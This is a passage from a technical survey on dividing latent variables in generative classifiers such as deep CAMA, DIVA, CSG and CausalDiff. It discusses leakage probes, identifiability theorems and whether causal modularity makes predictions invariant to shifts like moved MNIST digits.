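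At test time DIVA uses only the encoder for z_y and the class classifier, so it needs no domain label. Without its decoder, it is a discriminative classifier that was trained alongside a generative model. Ilse and colleagues excluded the classification model of Moyer and colleagues from their comparison because, they said, it requires the domain during inference, but the formulas in Moyer and colleagues' paper show that it does not.

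### The class label alone

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use no nuisance label of any kind. Their Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG) has a semantic group s and a variation group v, with the joint probability

p(s,v,x,y) = p(s,v) p(x|s,v) p(y|s).

In CSG, both s and v generate the image, but only s affects the label. Handwriting style does not determine a digit's class, so it belongs in v with position, whereas deep CAMA puts style in Z and position in M. Deep CAMA also treats the class as a cause of the image, while in CSG the class is a label that someone assigns after seeing the object, so the object's shape causes both the image and the label.

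Training maximises, on average over labelled images,

log q(y|x) + (1 / q(y|x)) E[ p(y|s) log( p(s,v) p(x|s,v) / q(s,v|x) ) ],

where the encoder q(s,v|x) supplies the draws of s and v, and q(y|x) is the average of p(y|s) over those draws. The first term rewards correct classification. The second resembles an ELBO, but gives more weight to draws whose s predicts the correct label. Images contain far more numbers than labels, so the second term would overwhelm the first, and Liu and colleagues scale it down.

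The lack of a link from v to y could separate the factors when, for example, photographs usually show desks in workspaces and beds in bedrooms. The background then helps predict the label, and an ordinary classifier will use it. Liu and colleagues argue that a well-fitted CSG should not, because the background still varies at random for a given piece of furniture, so mixing it into s makes the inferred s noisier and the predictions worse. They prove a version of this claim under conditions on the noise and the correlation. If every desk stood in a workspace, a model could not use the label to distinguish the object from its background.

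The argument applies only to nuisance information that changes the prediction. A coordinate of s could store position without affecting p(y|s), and the KL penalty need be no higher than if v stored it. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that different values of s always imply different label probabilities, but a trained network may not satisfy this assumption.

### A penalty on shared information

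CSG lets s and v correlate, and Liu and colleagues criticise DIVA and deep CAMA for assuming that their latent groups are independent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, adopt a similar causal graph but penalise the correlation. Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise from them. It receives s, which should determine the label, and v, which should hold everything else (they call the second group Z). Training minimises

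α E‖ ε̂(x_t,t,s,v) − ε ‖² + γ CE(s,y) + η I_CLUB(s;v) + λ KL( p(s,v|x) ‖ q(s,v) ).

- The first term is the error in estimating the noise ε in a noisy image x_t at step t. It is small if s and v help the model to reconstruct the image.
- The second is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts the label from s alone.
- The third estimates the mutual information between s and v.
- The fourth, as in a VAE, keeps the codes close to a prior q(s,v).

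The third term uses a learned distribution p(s|v):

I_CLUB(s;v) = E[ log p(s|v) ] over pairs from the same image − E[ log p(s|v) ] over unrelated pairs.

If v predicts the s of its own image much better than the s of another image, the two groups share information and the loss rises. Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive the penalty by expanding the mutual information between the observed data (image and label) and the latent groups. The expansion contains −I(s;v), a term they note is missing from the ELBO for similar causal models. *CLEAR* (2025) describes other ways to estimate I(s;v), in which a separate discriminator, trained in alternation with the main model, learns to distinguish real pairs of codes from shuffled ones.

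An independence penalty does not determine which group should store position. If s stores it and v ignores it, the two groups share no information and the penalty is zero. The penalty discourages duplication, which the KL term already penalizes, and discourages either group from holding information that helps predict the other. The other loss terms have to determine which group holds which factor, though the architecture may help. In CausalDiff, v only rescales the generator's internal features while s is added to them, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues intend to restrict v to something like style. The penalty can also conflict with the data. If desks appear mostly in workspaces, accurate codes for furniture and background must share information, and the penalty can reach zero only if one code loses some of its information.

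To classify an image, CausalDiff removes suspected adversarial noise, searches for the s and v that best reconstruct the denoised image, and then applies the classifier to s.

### What each design requires

| Design | Training labels besides the class | Inputs at test time | What should keep nuisance factors in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | clean or manipulated | image | m = 0 for clean images |
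| Variational Fair Autoencoder | value of the nuisance factor | image and nuisance value | the decoder receives the value; MMD penalty |
| Model of Moyer and colleagues | value of the nuisance factor | image | the decoder receives the value; bound on mutual information |
| DIVA | domain | image | priors that depend on the labels; auxiliary classifiers |
| CSG | none | image | only s predicts the label |
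| CausalDiff | none | image | only s predicts the label; penalty on shared information |

More detailed labels give a stronger signal about fewer factors. A recorded lighting direction specifies exactly what to remove, but doesn't help with a shift that nobody recorded. Deep CAMA's single-bit label covers every manipulation in the training set without identifying any of them, but it doesn't determine where in the latent space they are encoded. CSG and CausalDiff need the least labeling and rely most on assumptions about how the data were generated.

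### Probes for leakage

The usual test for leakage is to train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the nuisance factor from the part that should not contain it. Louizos and colleagues did this with the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. A linear probe identified the lighting direction with 96.1% accuracy from the raw image and 56.5% from z₁. A random forest, which can detect nonlinear patterns, scored 95.2% and 43.5%. Guessing among five equally common directions would give 20%, so the model removed much of the lighting information but left a good deal in z₁. Louizos and colleagues gave the probes random draws from the encoder instead of its mean because the extra noise helped invariance, which made the lighting direction harder to predict.

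The choice of probe affects whether a nuisance factor appears to have been removed. On medical records, where the nuisance factor was the patient's age, only the random forest predicted age from the Variational Fair Autoencoder's codes better than chance. A linear probe alone would have missed this information.

On census data, Moyer and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from the latent codes. It achieved 88.2% accuracy on codes from the Variational Fair Autoencoder and 77.6% on codes from their own model, while always choosing the majority gender gives 67.5%. Both models predicted the target label with 84.2% accuracy, so removing more gender information did not lower accuracy there. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the nuisance factor was age, a network trained to predict age from Moyer and colleagues' codes achieved 69.8% accuracy, slightly below the 72.5% from always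 choosing the majority class.

A probe can prove leakage but can't rule it out, because its log loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the code. That bound is the uncertainty about the factor before seeing the code minus the probe's average log loss. If a probe for the ten positions has a log loss of 1.50 nats, the code contains at least 2.30 − 1.50 = 0.80 nats about position. If the log loss is 2.30, the bound is zero, but a better probe might still detect information about position. Adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to make a probe fail while the probe is also training, has a related weakness. Moyer and colleagues point out that errors can arise because the probe falls short of the best possible one.

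Some published tests measure how much class information leaks into the nuisance groups, which is the less important direction. On the malaria images, Ilse and colleagues trained a small network to predict from each of DIVA's three groups whether a cell was infected, and tested it on a patient whose cells were not in the training data. They repeated this for ten patients. With z_y, accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 96.9% and always exceeded the share of the more common class. With z_d and z_x, it was about equal to that share or below it, so the test found no useful class information in the nuisance groups. But DIVA classifies from z_y, so the harmful leakage would be information about the *patient* in z_y, and this test did not measure it.

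Ilse and colleagues' evidence on that point is a plot for rotated MNIST in which the z_y codes form no visible clusters by rotation angle. Another plot shows some leakage of the angle into the residual group, where one coordinate of z_x correlates with it. That should not hurt DIVA's predictions, because the classifier ignores z_x. The check in *CausalDiff* is also visual. Zhang, Chen and colleagues projected the codes of 5,000 correctly classified photographs onto a plane and found that s clustered by class while v did not. This again concerns class information in the nuisance part. Because the classifier works from s, selecting correctly classified photographs also made clear clusters in s more likely.

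A code can score well on standard measures and still contain all the information about a factor. Bach and colleagues prove this by dividing a standard Gaussian into ten regions of equal probability and assigning one class to each. The codes as a whole match the prior perfectly, yet the class can be read from each code. Their examples concern class information in a style code, but the construction also works with ten positions. A good overall match between Z and its prior is therefore no evidence that Z lacks information about position.

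Bach and colleagues also found the problem in trained networks. Their main example has separate codes for content and style. On MNIST, its style codes matched the prior almost exactly, but a linear probe recovered the class from them with 100% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Because of this leakage, when they combined the content code of a chosen class with a random style code, an independent classifier recognised the chosen class in only 16% of the generated images. Matching the style codes to the prior separately for each class, much as Louizos and colleagues did for each nuisance value, reduced the probe's accuracy to 42.6% and raised the recognition rate to 66%. Across four remedies, the probe still recovered the class between 21% and 46% of the time.

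A probe may find information that the decoder does not use, so Bach and colleagues recommend also testing the decoder by recombining codes and examining the resulting images.

Another possible test is to predict one latent part from the other. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) trains regressors to predict the salient factors from the common ones and treats success as a sign of incomplete separation. For deep CAMA, this would mean predicting m from z. But the model would pass this test if Z encoded all the position information and M encoded nothing, because the regressor would have nothing to predict. The true shift is a better target, and it is known because the experimenters moved the digits themselves.

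Zhang and colleagues do not report probing deep CAMA's Z for nuisance information. Leakage there would do less direct damage than in DIVA or CSG, because deep CAMA classifies by comparing how well each class explains the image, rather than by predicting the class from a latent code. Position can help with that explanation whether it is stored in z or m. The greater risk is in test-time fine-tuning, which changes only the networks specific to M. If Z stores position, fine-tuning cannot correct how Z's own networks handle a shift absent from training.

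## When training data can determine the division

Even if a divided model fits unlimited training data perfectly, Z could contain position, because another arrangement of the latent variables might fit equally well. A model is *identifiable* if the data distribution and the model's assumptions together determine its latent factors, up to harmless relabelling. Swapping two coordinates within Z is harmless, but moving position from M to Z is not.

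### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Take two latent coordinates, a for position and b for slant, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Plotted on a plane, the draws form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Turning the cloud by 45° gives new coordinates:

a′ = (a − b)/√2, b′ = (a + b)/√2.

Rotating two independent standard Gaussian latent coordinates by 45° gives two new coordinates that are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first reverses this rotation generates the same images with the same probabilities, but moving a digit now changes both coordinates instead of one. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a rotation to show that an ordinary VAE is not identifiable.

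Class labels do not remove the problem in deep CAMA. Its prior for Z and M is the same for every class, so the decoder can undo the same rotation for every class, leaving p(x,y) for manipulated images unchanged. The ELBO may differ between the original and rotated arrangements because an encoder with independent coordinates can approximate the posterior better in one than in the other, but this difference does not show which coordinates belong in M.

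The same problem arises with non-Gaussian priors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any prior density with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Each map yields a second generative model with the same p(x). A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two models, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

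Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem applies to arbitrary generative processes and unlabelled data, so it does not rule out that real images may have structure a suitable model can exploit. It also concerns individual coordinates, whereas a divided model only has to keep two blocks of coordinates separate. Some failures of identifiability are also minor. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) shows that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when a model must also learn the distribution of its latent variables, but that the resulting ambiguity is small when there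 are many observed variables. A 45° rotation is a much larger ambiguity because it mixes position and slant equally.

### The theorem for CSG

In CSG, only the semantic group s affects the label, while the variation group v affects only the image. Exchanging the two groups therefore changes the model's predictions, which gives the data a chance to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues compare the learned model with a true model of the same form, which they suppose generated the data. Their theorem assumes:

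- *Additive noise.* The image is x = f(s,v) + μ, where μ is independent noise, and the class probabilities are g(s).
- *Invertibility.* Each noise-free image comes from exactly one pair (s,v), so f is bijective. Different values of s always give different class probabilities, so g is injective.
- *Smoothness.* f and g have bounded derivatives up to the third order.
- *A bounded log prior.* In both models, log p(s,v) and its first two derivatives stay within finite limits.

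The noise must also either be vanishingly small or have a suitable known distribution, such as a Gaussian.

If the learned model then matches the true distribution of images and labels exactly, it is *semantic-identified*. This means that a continuous, invertible map converts the true latent variables into the learned ones without changing what the model implies about the data. It also means that the learned s depends only on the true s, so it contains all the information in the true s and nothing from v. The learned v may still contain traces of s, but this does not affect predictions.

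The proof for Gaussian noise is short. Because the noise distribution is known, its effect on the distribution of images can be undone, and the two models must agree about the noise-free images and their class probabilities. Take an image that the true model generates from (s,v), and let s′ be the learned model's semantic value for it. With g′ as the learned version of g,

g(s) = g′(s′).

If v changes but s does not, as when the same desk appears in front of another background, the left side stays the same, so g′(s′) must too. Since g′ is injective, s′ cannot have changed. The learned s′ therefore does not depend on the background.

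This argument relies heavily on g being injective. Two clearly written 7s with different shapes both have a probability of almost exactly 1 of being labelled 7, so s can barely distinguish them. Ten class probabilities that sum to 1 have only nine degrees of freedom, so s can have at most nine dimensions if g is continuous and injective. With two classes, s can have only one dimension. The theorem therefore identifies something closer to the class probabilities than to a rich description of shape.

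The argument also needs every combination of s and v to be possible, which the bounded log prior ensures. Suppose 90% of desks are in workspaces and 90% of beds are in bedrooms. A model that stored only the background in s would predict the label correctly 90% of the time, while one that stored the object would always be correct, so the background model could not match the data. Liu and colleagues give this intuition for the theorem.

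If every desk stands in a workspace and every bed in a bedroom, both models are always correct. The log probability of a desk in a bedroom is then minus infinity, so the assumption fails.

Real datasets can come close to this failure even when the assumption holds. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues shifted each 0 about 5 pixels in one direction and each 1 about 5 pixels in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. In principle either digit can appear anywhere, but a 0 crosses the centre only about three times in ten million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the training set contains almost no direct evidence for separating a digit's shape from its position.

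### Error under a changed prior

A semantic-identified model can still make mistakes on new data. It has to infer s from a noisy image with the help of the prior, and the prior may have changed. Liu and colleagues bound the resulting error when the prior changes from p(s,v) to p̃(s,v) and everything else stays the same. Leaving out smaller terms in the noise,

E‖ŷ(x) − ỹ(x)‖² ≤ σ⁴ B_f⁴ B_g² F.

- The left side is the average squared error over images from the new distribution. Here ŷ(x) is the trained model's vector of class probabilities, and ỹ(x) is that of the best possible predictor for the new distribution.
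- σ² is the variance of the noise, summed over the pixels. Halving the standard deviation makes the bound 16 times smaller.
- B_f is the greatest rate at which the latent variables change as the noise-free image changes. It is large if very different latent values can produce nearly identical images.
- B_g is the greatest rate at which the class probabilities change with s.
- F is the Fisher divergence between the two priors, E‖∇log(p̃/p)‖², averaged over the new one. It measures how steeply the ratio of the priors varies, and it is zero if they are equal.

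Suppose s and v are single numbers, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, that are correlated in training but independent in the new data. F is about 1.1 if the training correlation is 0.5, 81 if it is 0.9, and 9,800 if it is 0.99. The guarantee therefore weakens rapidly as the training data approach the case where every desk stands in a workspace.

One variant that Liu and colleagues propose replaces p(s,v) with p(s)p(v) at prediction time, which discards the correlation between s and v. In the Gaussian example, this reduces F to zero. They also prove that if a semantic-identified model learns a new prior that exactly reproduces the distribution of unlabelled test images, its predictions are the best possible.

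Neither remedy is guaranteed to work for positions absent from the training data. If every training digit is centred, the prior probability of a digit in the corner is zero, so the log prior is unbounded and F is infinite. Zhang and colleagues designed deep CAMA mainly for shifts absent from training, which the CSG theorems do not cover.

### Auxiliary variables, pairs and domains

Other theorems replace CSG's assumption about the label with more information about each image. Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on an observed variable u, such as a time segment, with the latent coordinates independent given u. A rotation that leaves a single round distribution unchanged will generally change distributions that are stretched differently for different values of u, so the data can rule it out.

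If each of n coordinates has k parameters that vary with u, the theorem needs nk + 1 values of u that give sufficiently different parameters. For five coordinates whose means and variances both vary, that is 11 values. Under further smoothness conditions, the data then determine every coordinate, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. If the coordinates are Gaussian and only their means vary, a rotation remains possible because rotating the latent space also rotates the means, and the decoder can compensate.

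In simulations with five coordinates and 40 values of u, Khemakhem and colleagues' model learned codes that had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. Three kinds of VAE that did not use u failed to recover the factors. DIVA's domain and class groups also have priors that depend on labels, but its residual group has the same prior for every image, so the theorem does not cover the model as a whole.

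*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) considers a different kind of evidence, pairs made up of an image and an altered copy. The two images share their *content* but may differ in *style*. If the copy shows the same digit moved, content would include both the class and the handwriting, and style would be the position. The learned content code must be identical for both images in a pair. A code that depended on position would differ within some pairs, so a model that fits the pairs perfectly cannot have a content code that depends on position.

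Their theorem requires a smooth, invertible generating function, a positive density over the latent space, a known number of content coordinates, and some chance for every style coordinate to change. Content and style may be correlated, and content may even influence style. Under these conditions, the data determine the content block up to an invertible transformation.

However, content here means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, which may not be what a classifier needs. When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a network on pairs of small crops from rendered scenes, its code predicted the background colour perfectly, but a linear classifier using the code to identify the object scored 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. Adding colour distortion, so that the crops no longer shared a background colour, raised the score to 1.00. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) extends this approach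 from whole blocks to single factors. It shows that suitably designed alterations can identify each content factor up to order, scale and offset, if each factor has a distinct pattern of variance.

Pairs are often unavailable. Two hospitals, for example, may have images of similar cells but not of the same cells. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that content can still be identified, up to an invertible transformation, from several such domains. Content must have the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of style must differ enough between domains to distinguish content from any mixture of content and style. Specifically, for every region of the latent space that depends on style as well as content, at least two domains must give it different probabilities.

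Identifying style requires a further assumption. Earlier work, including that of Kong and colleagues (2022), assumed that the latent factors were statistically independent. Timilsina and colleagues instead assume that small changes in content and small changes in style alter the image in perpendicular directions. This may not hold for digits, because shifting and slanting a 7 both move ink sideways and can affect the same pixels. If the directions are not quite perpendicular, the style code picks up traces of content, but the content code remains free of style.

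### What deep CAMA's one-bit signal can determine

Zhang and colleagues say that deep CAMA disentangles Z from M, but they do not prove that the data determine this division. The CSG theorem does not apply, because deep CAMA's prior makes both latent groups independent of the class, so labels cannot distinguish them as they do in CSG. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues would need u to take at least 97 values, because the MNIST version has 96 latent dimensions, but the clean-or-manipulated label takes only two. Deep CAMA's objective also does not use the pairing between each original digit and its shifted copy, although anyone who shifts the training digits has both.

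*Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest theory. Its model has no class label, but one latent group is zero throughout the first dataset and varies in the second, just as M does in deep CAMA. The paper begins with a counterexample. Suppose Z has two coordinates and M has one, and we rotate the pair in Z by the angle m. Clean images have m = 0, so their codes stay the same. For manipulated images, the rotated pair is still a standard Gaussian for every value of m, so a decoder that undoes the rotation fits both datasets as well as before. But the code for a given style now depends on m. For example, a style with the code (1, 0) at m = 0 has the code (0, 1) after a quarter turn.

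This mixing is hard to detect because the rotated Z is statistically independent of M. A probe could not predict m from it, and a penalty on shared information would be zero. Class labels do not rule out the rotation either, because the decoder can undo it for every class. The example also violates the condition on domains in Timilsina and colleagues' theorem, because the region where the first rotated coordinate is positive depends on both Z and M but has a probability of one half in both the clean and the manipulated dataset.

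Lopez and colleagues then show that restricting the decoder can rule out such mixtures. If the true and learned generating functions are continuous, injective and piecewise affine, the two datasets together determine the blocks. A piecewise affine function consists of joined flat pieces, and ReLU networks compute functions of this kind. The restriction excludes a rotation whose angle varies with m, leaving only linear maps. A linear map that preserves the Gaussian prior is a fixed rotation or reflection, and the clean dataset forces it to keep the plane m = 0 in place. It must therefore also keep the perpendicular direction, M, in place.

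The theorem requires the right number of latent coordinates, and deep CAMA probably has too many. Two numbers are enough to describe a horizontal and a vertical shift, but M has 32. The decoder must either ignore the extra coordinates or use them for something else, such as handwriting style. If it ignores them, different codes produce the same image, so the decoder is not injective. It therefore remains possible that M only signals that an image has been manipulated, while Z stores its position.

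Lopez and colleagues ran simulations with five true coordinates in each group and scored separation on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model with the right number of coordinates, trained on the simple sum of the two ELBOs, scored 0.83. The score fell to 0.73, 0.66 and 0.58 when the varying group was increased to 7, 10 and 15 coordinates, mainly because information from the shared group leaked into the varying group. With 10 coordinates, an independence constraint raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77, but too strong a penalty reduced it to 0.32. The improvement supports a deep CAMA reviewer's suggestion to encourage independence between Z and M.

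With a perfect fit, the clean-or-manipulated label ensures that the decoder reproduces the clean images of each class when m = 0, but not that Z has the same meaning at other values of m. This ambiguity need not affect classification of images like those in training, because two models with the same p(x,y) give the same class probabilities when Bayes' rule is applied exactly, regardless of which latent variables encode position. The two models can still give different class probabilities for images with a shift that was absent from training.

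## Why the division is meant to make predictions invariant

Deep CAMA's claim to robustness rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A valid manipulation changes only M.
2. By modularity, the mechanism p(x|y,z,m) stays the same.
3. A model that has learned the mechanism can attribute the change to a new value of m and compare the classes as before.

Modularity guarantees only that the real mechanism stays fixed. The model must still learn that mechanism, and the altered image must still contain enough information to recover the class.

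The argument builds on work by Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012). In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, they treat digit recognition as inferring a cause from its effect, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image. They assume that the mechanism p(x|y) contains no information about how common each class is, so either can change without the other. They therefore recommend learning p(x|y) and deriving p(y|x) from it by Bayes' rule. Deep CAMA does this, with Z and M as further causes of the image.

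*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) describes an ideal version of the third step. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program would run a realistic 3D renderer over a library of objects, from every angle, until it reproduced the photograph, then return the object's name. If the mechanism is deterministic and the set of causes is finite, this search always finds a cause that produces the image or shows that none exists. Deep CAMA does something similar, but uses encoders to propose values of m and z instead of trying them all. The guarantee for exhaustive search assumes that the mechanism and its whole domain are already known, and it doesn't require the causes to be in two groups.

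### A fixed mechanism can give different answers

Suppose an input x is a single pixel, either white (x = 1) or black (x = 0), and two classes, A and B, are equally common. A manipulation, m = 1, darkens many of the pixels. The mechanism is:

| Probability of a white pixel | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Class B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the pixel is black, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for class A:

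- With m = 0, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11.
- With m = 1, 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44.
- If m is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.85) = 0.32.

The correct probability differs across the three cases even though the table is the same. The most likely class can change too. If 60% of inputs belonged to A, the probability of A given a black pixel would be 0.16 at m = 0, making B more likely, and 0.54 at m = 1, making A more likely.

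The manipulation also lowers the best achievable accuracy, because it destroys information about the class. With equally common classes, the best possible classifier is right 85% of the time at m = 0 but only 60% of the time at m = 1, even if it is given both the table and the value of m.

Zhang and colleagues do not maintain this distinction when they introduce test-time fine-tuning, where they say that modularity makes p(x|y) invariant. Modularity keeps p(x|y,z,m) fixed, but p(x|y) also depends on which values of m occur. In the example, the probability of a black pixel in class A rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

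The prediction does stay the same under a stronger condition. Suppose the manipulation rearranges the pixels reversibly, in the same way for every class, as when a digit moves without leaving the frame. Let T be the rearrangement for a particular m, and T⁻¹ its reversal. Then

p(x|y,m) = p(T⁻¹x|y, m=0), and so p(y|x,m) = p(y|T⁻¹x, m=0).

If a change to an image can be reversed and the classifier knows which change m was applied, a 7 moved away from the centre gets exactly the class probabilities it had in the centre. This no longer holds if part of the digit leaves the frame or random noise covers it, because those changes can't be reversed. Even when a change is reversible, the image may not reveal m. A rotation can be reversed, for example, but an image of a 6 doesn't show whether it is a 9 turned upside down.

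Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between *causal invariance*, where the mechanism that produces an image from its causes stays the same, and *inference invariance*, where the rule for inferring the causes from an image stays the same. The first implies the second if each image has only one possible set of causes. If a scrawled digit could be either a 3 or a 5, the inference depends on how common each digit is, which can differ between datasets.

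Class frequencies affect predictions even if nobody manipulates anything. The earlier image, which fits a 9 six times better than a 4, had a 0.2 probability of being a 4 when 60% of digits were 4s. If 90% were 4s, the probability would be 0.6. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) concludes that, for problems like this, there is generally no single predictor that is best in every domain, even among those that use only invariant features. However, the error can grow only in proportion to the change in class frequencies.

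### One latent vector gives the same probabilities

Nothing in the three-step argument explains why Z and M should be separate. To see what the separation adds, join them into one vector, u = (z,m), with the prior p(u) = p(z)p(m), and use the same decoder. Then

p(x|y) = ∫∫ p(x|y,z,m) p(z) p(m) dz dm = ∫ p(x|y,u) p(u) du.

In the MNIST version, which uses standard Gaussian priors, the joined latent vector is an ordinary 96-dimensional code, as in an undivided conditional VAE. The divided and undivided models therefore assign the same probability to every image in every class, so exact Bayes' rule gives the same prediction with either model.

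Inferring m from the image before choosing a class does not help either. In the pixel example, a black pixel makes m = 1 more likely, with a probability of 0.64. Weighting the predictions for m = 0 and m = 1 accordingly gives 0.36 × 0.11 + 0.64 × 0.44 = 0.32, the same as before. Knowing m would improve the prediction only if it were inferred from something else, such as other test inputs with the same manipulation. The pixel is black in 45% of inputs at m = 0 and 80% at m = 1, so a large unlabelled batch would reveal which value applied.

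The division can therefore matter only where the model treats the two parts differently. Deep CAMA does so in four places:

- *The null value.* Deep CAMA sets M, but not Z, to zero for clean images.
- *The encoder.* All candidate classes share one m, whereas an undivided encoder, q(u|x,y), can propose a different code for each class.
- *The network layout.* M and Z have separate branches in the decoder, which may restrict what it can learn.
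- *Selective updating.* Fine-tuning changes M's networks but not Z's.

The null value and the layout might help the model to generalise, but neither guarantees that it will. The shared m is a restriction, and an undivided encoder could be more accurate. Selective updating has the clearest purpose, which is to adapt the model to a new manipulation while protecting what it has learned about digits. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues suspected that the decomposition might not be necessary for robustness, and asked for theoretical or empirical evidence that it was.

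### Manipulations absent from training

Modularity applies to the real mechanism at every value of m, but the training data cover only some values. If every training digit is in the centre, two decoders can produce the same outputs for centred digits but completely different outputs for a digit on the left. Both fit the data, and modularity gives no reason to prefer either.

This is why Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the model on test images. Liu and colleagues object that fine-tuning is inconsistent with causal invariance, under which only the distribution of causes changes between datasets and the mechanism stays the same. The objection is too strong if fine-tuning only corrects a poor estimate of a fixed mechanism. But in that case the model had not yet learned the mechanism, so the third step of the argument did not yet apply.

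In their published NeurIPS rebuttal, Zhang and colleagues raised the same problem as an objection to a rival method, invariant risk minimization. This method is designed to learn a representation that supports the same predictor in several training environments. They argued that if those environments contain centred digits and digits shifted 50% to the left, the resulting classifier will probably fail on digits shifted 50% to the right. Deep CAMA has the same difficulty before fine-tuning, because centred and left-shifted digits do not determine what its decoder should generate for right-shifted digits.

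Two later papers that share an author with deep CAMA examine what would make such extrapolation possible. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, assume that an image x = g(c,s) has an invariant part c, which determines the label, and a changing part s, which takes a value outside the training range. They give two sets of conditions for recovering c from a single new image:

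- If s can affect every pixel, as position and camera angle do, the new s must be close to the training range, and images with different values of c must be clearly distinguishable. They also assume that c has finitely many values. A cat seen from the side may still be recognisable, while one seen from behind could pass for another animal.
- If s affects few enough pixels, the change can be as large as one likes. A cow is still recognisable when the background is the surface of the moon.

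Shifted digits belong to the first case. If the conditions carry over to deep CAMA, it should classify digits more accurately after a small unseen shift than after a large one, whether or not its latent space is divided.

*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers new combinations of familiar properties, such as a peacock eating ice cream. If both properties affect the same feature of the image, here the beak, the training data do not determine how that feature should look when they occur together. Determining this requires strong assumptions about the function that generates the image. The paper concludes that a property that never appears in the training data cannot be generated.

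Deep CAMA's graph has this structure, because class and position both affect the pixels. Suppose the training data contain 1s on the left and in the centre, but 7s only in the centre. A decoder that first drew a digit and then shifted it would automatically handle the unseen combination of a 7 on the left. Deep CAMA's decoder is made of general-purpose layers, so it has to learn that a shift works the same way for every class.

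### When class and nuisance are correlated

In the pixel example, suppose that 80% of A's training inputs but only 20% of B's had m = 1. A classifier that knows m and has learned this correlation assigns a black pixel at m = 1 to A with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.76.

If someone then sets m = 1 regardless of class, the correct probability is only 0.44. If the correlation reverses, so that 20% of A's inputs and 80% of B's have m = 1, the correct probability is 0.16.

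Deep CAMA assumes that M and Y are independent. One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues found this assumption simplistic but reasonable, since manipulations by definition do not affect the label. However, a factor can be correlated with the label without affecting it, as the background is in images of furniture. Zhang and colleagues argue that an intervention overrides any such correlation, but that argument does not cover the training images.

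An independent prior does not stop the decoder from learning this correlation. In Liu and colleagues' training digits, 0s are about 5 pixels left of the centre and 1s about 5 pixels right. Since the decoder receives the class, it can place a 0 at −5 + m and a 1 at 5 + m, where m is a standard Gaussian. This fits the training distribution of positions perfectly, with M independent of the class. If the two digits are equally common, it also lowers the KL term by about 0.69 nats compared with encoding the absolute position, because m doesn't need to encode which side the digit is on.

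The same value of m now means different positions for different classes. To explain a 0 centred 2 pixels right of the middle of the image, the model needs m = 7 under class 0 but m = −3 under class 1. The Gaussian prior therefore favours the wrong class by 20 nats, or odds of about 500 million to one. To classify the digit correctly, the model would need even stronger evidence from the pixels. The problem does not arise if the training digits have random shifts that do not depend on class.

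CSG stores the correlation in its joint prior p(s,v). The variant that discards it for prediction, CSG-ind, uses the independent prior

p⊥(s,v) = p(s) p(v).

Liu and colleagues describe the independent prior as a cautious, neutral belief about a correlation that nobody knows in advance. In the pixel example, it means answering 0.44 at m = 1 rather than 0.76. CSG-ind avoids training two encoders by training one for the independent prior and reweighting its draws by p(s,v)/p⊥(s,v) when fitting the training data. If desks and beds are equally common and 90% of each are in their usual rooms, a desk in a workspace has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and a desk in a bedroom has 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

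Liu and colleagues trained several models on the shifted 0s and 1s and tested them on digits in new positions. These are the mean accuracies over ten runs:

| Model | All digits centred | Random shifts around the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminative classifier | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| CSG | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| CSG-ind | 82.6% | 62.3% |

The ordinary classifier did worse than random guessing between two classes because it had learned to rely on position. CSG did much better, but the independent prior added only 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. In four tests on more realistic images, the gain was between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the correlation in the prior was probably not the main remaining obstacle. On the shifted digits, both versions of CSG also had to recognise digits in positions that were almost absent from the training data.

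A prior that treats the nuisance factor n and the label y as independent is not always safe, even if the model has learned the mechanism perfectly. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study datasets that share p(y) and p(x|y,n) but differ in how n depends on y. They define a *nuisance-randomised distribution*, in which n and y are independent. Whether a predictor based on this distribution works in every such dataset depends on whether the input mixes n and y.

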